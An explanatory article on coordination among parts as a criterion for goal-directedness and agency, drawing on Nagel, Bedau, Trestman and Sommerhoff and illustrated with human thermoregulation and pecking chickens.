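# Coordinated parts serving one goal as a criterion for agency

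## What the requirement says and who has proposed it

Concerted action is a criterion for goal-directedness that a system meets when several of its parts act together toward one result. The term is used in philosophy, cybernetics and biology in work on goal-directed systems, which are systems that tend to reach or keep a certain result despite disturbances. This definition of a goal-directed system doesn't require conscious purpose, so a thermostat can qualify as well as a hunting animal. It also covers many things that few people would say have a goal, so philosophers and systems theorists have proposed further conditions to exclude them. Coordination among parts is one of these conditions, and some accounts of agency include a version of it.

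When two people carry a sofa down a staircase, what each does depends on what the other does. When the one in front steps down, the one behind lowers her end, and when he stumbles, she takes more of the weight, which keeps the sofa roughly level. An hour later, the same two people are on the staircase again, but he is on the telephone and she is looking for her keys. Both are still busy, but either could leave without changing anything for the other. In a cell, a body or a crowd, it is much harder to tell coordinated activity from activity that merely happens at the same time, because an observer often has only a record of which parts were active and what resulted.

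### Plasticity, persistence and equifinality

The older criteria concern the behaviour of a system as a whole, not its parts. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University (not Thomas Nagel, the philosopher of mind), discussed them in his John Dewey Lectures of March 1977, the first of which was published that May as *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*. The philosopher Mark Bedau reports the definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external events that threaten to prevent that state. A woodpecker hunting for grubs shows both, because it can start from any of several trees and can continue the hunt after a gust knocks it off a trunk.

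The biologist Ernst Mayr tied goal-directedness to control by an inner programme. Patrick Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recalls that Nagel objected with the example of the knee-jerk reflex. A programme controls the reflex, but Nagel did not count it as goal-directed because it lacks persistence.

Equifinality is closely related to plasticity. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, take the term from the systems theorist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and define it as reaching the same final state from many different initial conditions. Plasticity also includes reaching that state by different routes from a single starting point. Anyone who claims either must say in what respect the end states are the same. When Cool and colleagues disturbed self-maintaining computer patterns, the patterns often regained their shape but moved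 in a new direction, which the paper calls partial equifinality.

Plasticity and persistence are too easy to satisfy. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if nudged away. A damped pendulum disturbed by gusts of wind also returns to rest. Nagel himself conceded, in a passage Bedau quotes, that the two features belong to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". If every such process were goal-directed, the concept would be too broad to be useful. Bedau adds that a defective system would count as having the wrong goal, since it would be plastic and persistent with respect to whatever state its defect produced. He calls the search for a condition that excludes marbles and pendulums the equilibrium problem.

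### What Nagel, Trestman and Heylighen added

Nagel answered the equilibrium problem by adding a third condition. As Bedau gives it, the variables that govern a goal-directed system must be "orthogonal", so that at any moment, and within limits, each could take any of its values whatever values the others have. This is a demand for independence, though it is easy to mistake for a demand that parts cooperate. Suppes also reads the condition this way, as requiring that no known law of nature connects the variables. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds it "somewhat obscure" and explains it by its purpose, which is to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, such as the marble's descent. Michael Trestman, a philosopher who revived the subject in 2012, describes orthogonality as a relation between stimulus and response in which the stimulus must not fix the response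 in an inevitable, law-like way.

These readings differ over which things must be independent of which, and Bedau complains that Nagel left this unclear. The condition does not amount to coordination on any of them, because it requires only that the parts could have varied separately. Coordination also requires that they vary together in a way that serves a result.

Nagel comes closest to concerted action in the general view he defends, that a system is goal-directed "in virtue of the organization of its parts", in words Okasha quotes. This is a premise about where to look for goal-directedness, and it provides no test for telling one organization from another.

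A smaller disagreement concerns dates. Suppes writes that Nagel's 1961 book, *The Structure of Science*, did not discuss the problem of independent variables. Bedau, however, cites pages of that book for both the independence condition and the exclusion of the simple pendulum, so Suppes probably dates the idea too late. Bedau and Okasha both trace it back to Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950).

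Bedau adds coordination as a separate condition when he tries to repair Nagel's proposal. He imagines a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back to its resting point, but adding the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal. Bedau suggests that this may be because the two forces do not work together. The repaired condition would then require at least two restoring variables that are independent but coordinated.

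Bedau rejects the requirement because he thinks some complex equilibrium systems would still meet it and a genuine case would not. In Nagel's own example, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, and together they keep the blood at about 90 per cent water. Each responds directly only to the concentration of water in the blood, so Bedau concludes that they are no more coordinated than gravity and magnetism.

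The objection depends on a narrow sense of coordination, in which one part must respond directly to the other. Kidneys and muscles do affect each other indirectly through the blood, because each changes the concentration to which the other responds. But if indirect influence counts, the magnetic pendulum would also meet the requirement, because gravity moves the bob and the bob's position sets the magnet's pull. Something like orthogonality in Trestman's sense still separates the two cases. Physical law alone fixes the magnet's pull at each position, whereas a kidney with different regulation could respond differently to the same blood. Independence and coordination therefore seem to help little with the equilibrium problem unless they are combined.

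Bedau thinks that no condition on causes and variables will solve the problem, because goal-directed behaviour must also be of value to something. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as any other marble would, but its movement contributes to the creature's goal of keeping its balance. If he is right, evidence of coordination can never establish a goal without some further fact about who or what benefits. Defenders of a purely causal account would reply that the creature also differs from a bare marble and bowl in its causal organization. Bedau answers that a solar system may also contain a simple equilibrium system within a complex whole and still have no goal.

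In 2012, Trestman added a requirement of coherence, meaning that a system's convergence on a result has to fit with the rest of its behaviour. He calls the whole condition "coherent dynamical convergence". Coherence in this sense is broader than cooperation among organs or components at one moment, because it can also relate what an animal does now to what it does at other times.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen introduced the phrase "concerted action" into this history. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* reviews attempts to define goal-directedness through observable characteristics and lists five: equifinality, plasticity, persistence, concerted action and negative feedback (a response that reduces the deviation that triggered it). Heylighen explains all five by treating a goal as an attractor, a state toward which a system moves from a range of starting points. His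 abstract presents the list as a review of earlier work but does not attribute concerted action to Nagel, Trestman or anyone else.

Cool and colleagues repeat the list as "classical criteria" but drop negative feedback. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of the research programme at Heylighen's centre in Brussels, groups concerted action with plasticity and persistence as features that help a system maintain itself under disturbance. Neither source defines "concerted action". The same problem plausibly passed in a direct line from Nagel through Trestman to Heylighen, but their ideas differ. The "third criterion", whichever one follows plasticity and persistence, can mean independence in Nagel, coherence in Trestman or joint action in Heylighen.

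### Five ways to occur together without coordination

A usable statement of the requirement has to combine these strands. Several parts of a system act in concert for a goal if each could have behaved otherwise, their behaviour is interdependent (directly or through something they jointly affect), and that interdependence helps bring about the goal. The goal here is the result that the system's behaviour tracks, which need not be the benefit that explains why the behaviour evolved. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day in response to light. Wright took their goal to be constant light, while Okasha thinks the advantage may well be avoiding predators. Evidence that parts cooperate to keep the light constant would be evidence only about the goal, not about why the behaviour evolved.

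Parts can be active together, and even produce something useful together, without meeting this standard. In the simplest case, this happens by chance. For example, a draught might blow a door shut just as a heater comes on, so that the room warms faster than it would have with the door open. If the door stays open the next day, the heater runs exactly as before, because it doesn't respond to the door.

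Fixed physical linkage is easier to mistake for coordination. One end of a seesaw rises as the other sinks because the plank is rigid, though it looks as if one end is compensating for the other. A common cause can produce an equally tight pattern among unconnected parts. Moored boats, for example, rise and fall together because the same swell lifts them all.

In other cases the parts contribute to one result but don't adjust to each other. Suppose five identical pumps are draining a flooded cellar. When one breaks down, the other four carry on at the same rate, and the water falls more slowly. If they had sped up to cover the loss, there would be some reason to call them coordinated, so parts that do the same job can be coordinated, but doing the same job isn't enough to show that they are. Parts with separate aims can also happen to produce one result. If each shopkeeper in a street sweeps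 the pavement outside her own door, the whole street ends up clean, though nobody was trying to clean it. A shopkeeper whose neighbour stops sweeping has no reason to sweep any further.

No single observation rules out all five explanations. Repetition is evidence against chance, but a seesaw and a row of boats also repeat their patterns indefinitely. Interfering with one part is more informative. If an investigator holds one boat still, the others keep bobbing, which shows that their motion has a common cause. Holding one end of a seesaw stops the other end too, so the investigator must instead show that the two parts can move independently. For the pumps and the shopkeepers, the investigator needs to see what the remaining parts do when one fails, and whether they do it for the shared result or for a narrower one of their own.

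### Coordination in accounts of agency

Many definitions of agency include a goal, but being goal-directed is not the same as being an agent. Philip Ball, in a 2023 report for the John Templeton Foundation, describes agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, and adds that biology lacks a widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises. Under that description every agent is goal-directed, but a goal-directed system may not be an agent if agency has other requirements.

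Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published an influential definition of agency in 2009. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) present it in four parts in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with the environment, and steers what happens to it according to those goals. A system must meet all four conditions to be an agent. Having a goal is therefore only part of the definition, and the definition does not include coordination among the agent's components. A single unit with no parts to coordinate would be an agent if it could meet the four conditions.

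*A Matter of Time*, a 2026 work on the general theory of agency, makes a related distinction between goal-directedness and autonomy. It locates the most basic goal of an autonomous system in the system's own organization, which events can preserve or destroy. A machine's goal, by contrast, usually comes from an outside observer or designer. The position at CLEA links the two properties more closely. On this view, a self-producing organization counts as goal-directed only if it has to act to maintain itself and succeeds even under disturbance, and such an organization already exhibits agency. A convection cell, the circular flow in a liquid heated from below, does not qualify, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy it.

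Coordination does appear in the account of Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*. They ask when an organism as a whole, and not merely something inside it, is the cause of what it does, and they propose eight criteria, each a matter of degree. The fourth is holistic integration: the parts "constantly act in concert", influencing and constraining one another so as to maintain the pattern of the whole. (Their second criterion, persistence, means only that the system lasts through time, which is not what Nagel meant by the word.)

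Potter and Mitchell's main example is a bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient. In a textbook account, a receptor in the membrane starts a chain of signals that ends at the flagellum, which drives the cell. They point out that the cell's metabolic state constantly modulates this pathway, so the same stimulus can lead to different movement. In *E. coli*, the signalling pathway for heat shock can also alter the activity of the pathway for respiration. They conclude that no single part of the cell is the cause of the swimming, since each part's activity depends on the others.

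This is good evidence against the simple chain, and it bears directly on whether the parts depend on one another. It is weaker evidence of concerted action, because dependence between two pathways may help the cell, harm it or make no difference. The metabolic case is the stronger of the two if the adjustment makes the cell's movement suit its needs. The link between heat shock and respiration would need similar support. Richard Watson's *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) also approaches minimal agency through the relation between parts and wholes, but it offers this as a perspective and does not advocate a strict definition.

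Judging whether a system's parts work together toward one goal also depends on where the system ends. Abel and colleagues argue that there are often several reasonable places to draw an agent's boundary. If the system is only an orchestra's players, the conductor is an outside cause that makes them all start together. But the conductor also listens and slows the strings when the horns fall behind, so counting the conductor as part of the system makes them one of the parts that do the coordinating.

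## Body temperature: several effectors, one controlled quantity

The skin, sweat glands and muscles keep the temperature deep inside the body close to 37 °C. Physiologists call them effectors because they carry out the body's responses. For a long time physiologists described the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, as comparing the body's temperature with a fixed target and directing the effectors accordingly. Many now doubt that anything plays this role. If the effectors are coordinated, they may be coordinated without joint instructions.

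### Nagel's directively organized system

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel used the term "directively organized" for systems arranged in a way that produces goal-directed behaviour. He considered a system with three parts, A, B and C, and a state G of the whole system that depends on all three. He called a change in A a primary variation if it would take the system out of G when B and C stayed the same. The system is directively organized with respect to G if B and C then change so as to keep it in G or return it to G. He treated outside disturbances in the same way, by adding a variable for the state of the environment.

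The parts can compensate only within some range of changes, and the wider the range, the more directively organized the system is. Nagel's definition does not specify how B and C change. A central thermostat would satisfy it, and so would several separate devices, each with its own sensor. An investigator can therefore establish that a system is directively organized before knowing how it works.

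For body temperature, G is a core temperature within a narrow band, roughly 36 to 38 °C. Metabolic rate is the rate at which the body produces heat, and shivering raises it. Blood flow to the skin affects how much heat reaches the surface and escapes into cooler air, while sweat removes heat as it evaporates. When a woman walks out of a warm house into snow, she loses heat faster. The vessels in her skin narrow, and if that isn't enough, she shivers. When she runs, her metabolic rate rises first, and her skin vessels and sweat glands compensate. So heat production can either disturb core temperature or help correct it.

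A person's body temperature is steady when the rate at which she produces heat equals the total rate at which she loses it from her skin to the air and by sweating.

| Invented situation | A: heat produced | B: lost from skin | C: lost by sweating | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Running, B and C unchanged | 300 | 80 | 20 | +200 |
| Running, B and C compensate | 300 | 160 | 140 | 0 |
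| Resting, B and C as in running | 100 | 160 | 140 | −200 |

A surplus of 200 watts would warm a person of 70 kilograms by about 3 °C in an hour, which would soon take her out of G. The last row shows that the extra heat loss helps only because she is producing more heat. If she were resting, it would cool her as fast as the uncompensated run would warm her. Combinations other than 160 and 140 watts also work. On a hot day, when her skin can lose only 50 watts to the air, sweating has to remove 250. If B can never exceed 160 watts and C can never exceed 600, compensation fails once she produces more than 760.

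### Pendulums, marbles and buffers

The pendulum and the marble in a bowl also seem to satisfy this analysis, because displacing either one changes the force on it in a way that brings it back. A chemical buffer, a solution that resists changes in acidity, looks even more like a regulated body because it contains several substances. A litre of water containing a tenth of a mole each of acetic acid and acetate has a pH of about 4.8. Adding a hundredth of a mole of strong acid lowers the pH by only about 0.09, because the acetate takes up most of the added hydrogen ions. The same amount of acid would lower the pH of a litre of pure water from 7 to 2. The buffer's pH settles slightly below its old value, much as a runner's temperature settles slightly above its resting value.

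In 1977 Nagel replied that the variables must be orthogonal, meaning free to vary separately. The pendulum doesn't meet this requirement. If the bob has mass m and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the force pulling it back along its arc is mg sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity. With the same bob and the same gravity, moving the bob from 5 degrees to 10 always changes the force. Nagel defined a primary variation by what would happen if the other variables stayed the same, so the pendulum has no primary variation for the force to compensate for.

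The same reasoning explains why coordination needs independence. One part compensates for another only if it could have failed to do so and the result would then have been lost. Sweat glands can fail when a runner takes a drug that blocks sweating, and the runner may then overheat. The restoring force on a pendulum, however, can't fail while gravity and the pendulum remain as they are.

Compensation makes the parts depend on each other over time, but this is compatible with their independence, or orthogonality, which concerns only the values that can occur together at one moment. In the first minute of a run, for example, heat production may already have reached 300 watts while the skin and sweat glands are still losing only 100. The three variables can have these values together, but they don't keep them for long, because the body warms and heat loss rises.

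Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, a device that steadies the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which spread apart as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve. In a passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel says that when the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No known law of nature alone links the two. If one did, Nagel says, the engine and governor would no longer count as goal-directed.

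Buffers are harder to exclude, because whether they pass Nagel's test depends on the timescale the investigator uses. When an acetate buffer is in equilibrium, the concentration of hydrogen ions multiplied by that of acetate and divided by that of acetic acid equals a constant. Any two of the concentrations fix the third, so the buffer fails the test. But when a chemist adds acid, the three concentrations depart from that ratio for a tiny fraction of a second. On that timescale they can vary separately, and the reaction restores the ratio, much as sweating brings body temperature back down during a run.

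### How far independence depends on the description

Nagel accepted that whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on what is known at the time. Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book in which he wonders whether the same system may often be classified in different ways, depending on the observer's perspective and assumptions. Before Newton, many natural philosophers regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought both were moving toward their "natural places". As physics improved, neither counted as goal-directed any longer. Suppes adds that Nagel was content to define independence relative to the laws known at the time, and regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science.

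If independence is relative to known laws, discovering a law could end a system's goal-directedness without changing anything in the system. It would be better to define independence by the laws that actually hold, known or unknown. People in the past would then have been mistaken about whether smoke was goal-directed, and we may be mistaken about other cases now.

That repair doesn't settle which variables to use. A pendulum fails the test if the variables are its angle and the force on the bob, but passes if they are its angle and speed, because the bob can have many different speeds at a given angle. Nagel could answer that his analysis concerns the states of different parts, while angle and speed both belong to the bob. An investigator can also test whether one part can be altered without immediately changing the others, as skin vessels and sweat glands can. The investigator still has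 to decide what counts as a part, but can then check by experiment whether the chosen parts are separable.

Bedau tries several versions of the condition. If it requires only any two independent variables, a pendulum can meet it by hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature, or from a balloon whose height changes the pull of gravity, yet neither pendulum acquires a goal. If the disturbing forces must instead be independent of the restoring forces, these pendulums fail the condition, but so do most genuinely goal-directed systems, because when such a system works well, its restoring forces match the disturbances and so depend on them.

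Nagel had already met this difficulty in the work of the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, and answered it by making an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. The governor's arms follow the engine's speed because of how the machine is put together, and taking it apart destroys the match. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing brings a displaced marble back, so the bowl's structure also helped produce the balance.

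This is a good objection to any test that relies on dismantling the system, and testing the intact system partly answers it. If the load on a working engine suddenly drops, the engine speeds up before the governor's arms spread, so speed and spread can vary separately while the governor is connected. In an intact, rigid bowl, the restoring force on a marble is always the same at a given point on the side. But a buffer also lags briefly, so a lag establishes at most that the parts can vary separately, not that they vary for the sake of a result.

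Perhaps the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because its cause is too simple and direct, as the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's work suggests. Bedau answers with a deliberately absurd pendulum. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The band's length depends on the temperature, which depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The apparatus is very complicated, but it has no more of a goal than a plain pendulum. Many of its parts can vary separately, but they don't act together, since the traffic doesn't change when the bob needs a stronger pull.

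All these arguments assume that marbles and pendulums must be excluded. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they knew which cases were goal-directed and tested their definitions against those cases, and he doubts that this assumption was justified. Since Nagel's property comes in degrees, one could instead say that a marble in a bowl has it to a very small degree. That would make little difference to concerted action, because the marble would still be a single moving part with nothing to coordinate with.

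Douglas Ehring's 1984 criticism of Nagel's theory concerns how to identify the goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly misses its mark, so that it wounds its victims and seldom kills them. Judged by the result it keeps reaching, the bird's goal is to wound, but its real goal is to kill. Orthogonality does not solve this problem, because the bird's eyes, wings and talons can vary separately and may adjust to one another perfectly well. Tugby considers treating goal-directedness as a real disposition that a system's behaviour may fail to display. The bird could then have the goal of killing, but an observer would still need a way to find this out.

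### Temperature loops without a thermostat

Andrej Romanovsky (2006), in *Thermoregulation*, describes temperature control as a set of independent loops with no single controller. Each loop has its own path from temperature sensors and its own path to an effector. Nothing has to combine the readings into one body temperature or compare that figure with a target. Romanovsky writes that "coordination between thermoeffectors is achieved through their common controlled variable, body temperature". The physiologist Luca Imeri (2017) quotes this sentence in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*. He used to teach medical students in Milan that the hypothalamus contains a thermostat with a set point, and he describes replacing that lecture after reading Romanovsky's work.

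One reason for this view is that different effectors start working at different temperatures. Narrowing the skin's blood vessels uses little energy and begins after a small drop in temperature. Shivering uses much more and begins only if the temperature falls further. The responses to heat follow a similar sequence. According to *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, skin vessels widen to increase heat loss during mild warming, while sweating dominates when the warming is more severe.

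Imeri argues that the thresholds alone can explain this order, so there is no need to suppose that a central controller activates the low-energy effectors first. But this doesn't rule out a central controller, because a thermostat wired to use vasoconstriction before shivering would produce the same sequence.

The nerve pathways provide more direct evidence of the kind of independence that Nagel's condition requires. Morrison (2016), in *Central control of body temperature*, describes parallel but distinct pathways from the brain to the skin's blood vessels, to the muscles that shiver and to brown fat, a tissue that burns fuel to produce heat. Because these pathways are separate, one response can fail or change while the others carry on. The separation is less complete on the incoming side, since in Morrison's account the three pathways share signals from temperature sensors in the outer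 body. Imeri also allows that loops may share some components.

Defenders of separate loops also argue from evolution. The effectors probably evolved one at a time, each added to those already there. If each new one had a suitable threshold, they could have worked together without nerve connections to coordinate them. This argument makes separate loops plausible, but only anatomy and experiment can show whether such connections exist.

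On this account, the body's usual temperature is the balance point at which the loops that warm the body and those that cool it settle. Imeri compares it to a stick standing loosely in the ground while ropes pull it in different directions. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) even calls this a consensus, and describes the system as "a dynamic federation of independent thermoeffector loops".

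The consensus isn't complete. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* still attributes the coordination of heat production and heat loss to a thermostat in the hypothalamus with a set point for core temperature. Cheung, in *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial*, describes three competing models and suggests that the dispute has lasted partly because no single organ dominates heat balance as the kidneys dominate fluid balance. In one of these models, the body regulates its heat content, and its temperature is only a result. If that model is right, the effectors may still be coordinated, but Nagel's G would have to be a certain heat content rather than a temperature.

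### In concert or side by side

*Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels*, a study of nerve cells in the hypothalamus, treats the way the brain coordinates these responses as unresolved. It adds that under the theory of independent effectors, the body gives "the appearance of coordinated action" without a controller. Whether the coordination is only apparent depends on what each effector does when another changes.

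The invented runner shows what to expect. Suppose each of her loops responds to core temperature and to nothing else. Her skin loses 80 watts at 37.0 °C and 40 more for every tenth of a degree above that, up to its limit of 160. Sweating removes 20 watts until she reaches 37.2 °C, and then 40 more for every further tenth. When she produces 300 watts, her temperature settles at 37.5 °C, where the skin loses 160 watts and sweating removes 140. Now suppose that something prevents her skin vessels from widening, so that the skin still loses only 80. Her temperature climbs to 37.7 °C, and at that point sweating removes 220 watts. It has made up the whole shortfall, at the cost of a fifth of a degree, although no signal passed from the vessels to the sweat glands. (In a real body, sweating works less well if little warm blood reaches the skin, which the example ignores.)

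The five pumps in the flooded cellar would do the same if each had a float switch at a different height. If one broke down, the water would rise until it triggered the next pump's switch. The pumps would respond to one another's failures through the water level, without any wires connecting them. Effectors linked only by temperature can depend on one another in the same way, so separate pathways don't prove that they work independently.

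But compensation through a shared variable is not enough for concerted action, because Bedau's magnetic pendulum shows it too. If someone removes the magnet while a steady wind is blowing, the bob moves further out and gravity pulls it back harder. As with the kidneys and muscles, the difference is that sweating could have responded differently to the same temperature.

Because the thresholds can vary, they can be well or poorly matched. Suppose sweating began at 36.8 °C and shivering stopped only at 37.2 °C. Between those temperatures a person would sweat and shiver at once. The two effectors would work against each other, wasting water and energy, while her temperature stayed steady. An investigator therefore cannot tell from temperature alone whether effectors are working together, and has to record what each one is doing as well.

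Fever is a natural test of whether the temperature control loops are coordinated. Imeri explains that the disease shifts the thresholds of the different loops, and the balance point rises with them. If only the threshold for shivering rose, to 39 °C for example, the patient would begin to sweat long before the shivering stopped. Instead the loops shift together, which is better evidence of coordination than a steady temperature is. A single chemical signal released during the illness might move all the thresholds at once. This common cause would explain why the thresholds move together, but not why the new ones still suit one another.

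Fever also bears on Ehring's bird. At 38 °C, a patient whose fever is still rising may shiver under a blanket, while a marathon runner at the same temperature sweats heavily. The runner's thresholds haven't changed, but her muscles are producing heat faster than her body can lose it. Neither is at 37 °C, but their effectors push in opposite directions, so an observer can tell a changed goal from a missed one. Similarly, if the bird turns and strikes again after wounding its prey, wounding was probably not its goal.

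The claim that body temperature links the loops should also specify which temperature is meant. Kanosue, Crawshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Concepts to utilize in describing thermoregulation*, argue that physiologists should treat the temperature of the surroundings as a feedforward input, a signal that prompts a response before the disturbance reaches the core. A person who steps into cold air may begin to conserve heat while her core is still at 37 °C. At that moment core temperature can't be what links her effectors, though skin temperature could be. Alternatively, the skin's signal might set off several responses at once, without any depending on the others.

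An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by holding core and skin temperature constant from outside while blocking one effector. If the loops affect each other only through temperature, the activity of the remaining effectors should not change. If it increases, some other signal must connect them, perhaps through a central controller. The experimenter would then have to let the temperature vary again, because loops that don't respond to each other at a fixed temperature may still compensate for each other in an ordinary body, where the failure of one effector changes the temperature to which the others respond.

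## A pecking chicken and a hawk: matched responses and coherent behaviour

An overheating runner's skin and sweat glands have several minutes to correct the error, but a chicken pecking at a grain of wheat has only a fraction of a second, and a peck that lands in the wrong place has failed. Gerd Sommerhoff compared a real chicken with a fake one whose pecks don't respond to the grain. If a grain happens to lie under the fake chicken's beak, both birds hit it. Trestman, who takes up the example, notes that a single peck from each might not reveal the difference if the fake chicken looked real enough. But the real chicken would have pecked somewhere else if the grain had been somewhere else.

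### Directive correlation

Sommerhoff called the relation between a real chicken's peck and the grain "directive correlation". In his definition, a circumstance and a response both depend on an earlier variable, which he called the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common". Here the coenetic variable is the place where the grain falls, the circumstance is where the grain lies when the beak lands, and the response is where the beak lands. The result is a grain in the beak. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance if two conditions hold. First, if the coenetic variable had taken a different value, within some range, the circumstance and the response would both have changed and would still have matched. Second, only matching pairs of circumstance and response produce the result.

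The earlier variable and the circumstance are easier to tell apart with a walking beetle than with a grain that stays where it fell. Suppose a beetle crosses the yard at 5 centimetres per second and a peck takes a fifth of a second. The beetle moves 1 centimetre during the peck, so the chicken has to aim 1 centimetre ahead of it to catch it. When the peck starts, the chicken can see the beetle's position and speed, which determine where the beetle will be when the peck ends. The beetle's final position can't have caused the aim, because the aim came first. The two match because both depend on the beetle's position and speed at the start of the peck.

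A small table can show what matching involves. A grain can lie to the left, in the centre or to the right, and the chicken can peck in any of those places.

| | Pecks left | Pecks centre | Pecks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain on the left | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Grain in the centre | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| Grain on the right | Miss | Miss | Hit |

Three of the nine pairs are hits. A bird that was equally likely to peck at each spot, wherever the grain was, would hit the grain one time in three. Its chance of ten hits in a row would be 1 in 3^10, or about 1 in 59,000. Ten straight hits therefore make random pecking very hard to believe.

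Ten hits in a row rule out the fake chicken only if the experimenter also varies where the grain lies. If the grain is in the centre nine times out of ten, a fake chicken that always pecks the centre has about a 35 per cent chance of ten hits in a row. If the experimenter draws the grain's position at random each time, that chance falls to 1 in 59,000. The same figure applies to any bird whose pecks take no account of the grain, so the experimenter needn't know the bird's habits in advance.

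Trestman uses two stranger birds to show that dependence on the grain is still not enough. One always pecks to the left of the grain. The other pecks at the mirror-image spot on the opposite side of its body, so it hits only grains in the centre. Anyone who knows where the grain is can predict this second bird's pecks perfectly, yet over many trials it eats no more often than a bird that pecks at random. Trestman also uses these birds to explain orthogonality. A real chicken's accurate peck is a free response in the relevant sense because a differently organized chicken could have responded to the same grain with a different peck.

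Live chicks are less reliable than the one in the table. Murphy (2014) reports an earlier finding that two out of three pecks at wheat grain and pellets brought in no feed. Random pecking in the table happens to have the same one-in-three success rate, but the comparison is misleading because a real floor has far more than three places to peck, and a chick can hit a grain without swallowing it. Suppose a peck in the right place brings in a grain a third of the time and a peck in the wrong place never does. With three places to choose from, an accurate chick would get 30 grains from 90 pecks and a random one would get 10. Matching improves the chance of success without guaranteeing it, so Sommerhoff's definition needs loosening to fit a live bird.

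Under this definition, the coenetic variable is a common cause of the circumstance and the response, just as the swell makes moored boats rise and fall together. Nothing depends on the boats moving in step, whereas the chicken gets its grain only if the peck matches the grain's position. But this difference doesn't always identify the bird as the source of the match. A hidden operator could roll a die to choose a spot, put the grain there and swing a puppet chicken's beak to the same spot. The peck would match the grain on every roll. An investigator could test whether the bird itself responds to the grain by moving the grain after the operator has let go of it. The puppet would then peck at bare ground. Directive correlation always holds with respect to a particular source of variation, and the puppet has it for the die roll but not for the investigator's moving of the grain.

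### Implicit and explicit goals

A chicken can meet Sommerhoff's definition without knowing what it is doing. Trestman calls this kind of goal-directedness implicit, because it consists only in a causal pattern in the system's behaviour. Explicit goal-directedness requires the system to represent the state it is trying to reach, as a woman looking for her keys has the keys in mind. Okasha points out that scientists who study animal minds usually mean the explicit kind when they debate whether animals' behaviour is goal-directed. He also cites Nagel's example against treating it as the only kind. Nagel thought a tadpole's development into a frog was genuinely goal-directed, although no state of the tadpole is much like a desire or a belief.

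A device's explicit goal can differ from its implicit one. Tugby cites a remark by the cyberneticists Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that a weapon might be organized to kill innocent people although its designer intended something else. The designer's goal is explicit and the weapon's is implicit. An observer trying to predict where the weapon will go would do better to study the weapon than the designer's intentions.

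Trestman distinguishes both kinds of goal from evolutionary function, the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. Some things have a function but no goal. In Okasha's example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Conversely, someone who spends an afternoon looking for seashells has a goal, whether or not the activity has an evolutionary function. Trestman expects the goal and function of an animal's behaviour to agree in most cases, and he regards this as a fact about how evolution and development shape behaviour.

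Trestman wants the implicit notion because scientists often use it before they know how a behaviour works or why it evolved. Robert Jackson, for example, has described in detail how some jumping spiders invade other spiders' webs and take detours to reach their prey. Trestman says that such descriptions often help researchers go on to explain the mechanism, though knowing a mechanism can also lead them to re-examine the behaviour. This shows that implicit goal-directedness is a useful description, but not that having a goal consists in nothing more than the pattern described. Okasha makes the corresponding point against Nagel, who had objected to Mayr's inner programmes partly because nobody can observe them. How people recognize a goal is a separate question from what makes something a goal, and the answer to the first is at best a fallible guide to the second.

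### The hawk and other misleading results

Trestman agrees that orthogonality excludes a pendulum, but argues that it fails to exclude some other counterexamples, including a hawk whose explicit goal is to please its missing master. He concedes that describing this wish may have swayed his readers' intuitions, and adds that the hawk doesn't strictly need to have it, since explicit and implicit goals can differ. The concession matters because his account is purely causal. If the example worked only because readers sympathized with the hawk's wish, it would be evidence about explicit goals and wouldn't support the causal account.

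The mirror-pecking chicken is an example that doesn't involve wishes. Wherever the grain lies, the chicken pecks at the mirror-image spot, and if someone moves the grain before the strike, it changes its aim accordingly. Physical law alone doesn't make it peck there. Its behaviour is plastic, persistent and orthogonal with respect to landing its beak in the mirror-image spot, but few people would say that this was its goal. Sommerhoff's definition is no stricter. The table allows six ways to assign a different peck to each position of the grain, and each is directively correlated with respect to some result, even if that result is only that the beak lands where that rule specifies.

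An ordinary chicken pecking in soft ground raises the same problem, because each accurate peck both brings in a grain and leaves a dent. The same three pairs in the table produce both results. Persistence can sometimes show which result is the goal. On concrete, the chicken can still get the grain but can't make a dent, and it doesn't peck harder to make one. But if it always lives on soft soil, the two results always occur together, and an observer who only watches has no such evidence.

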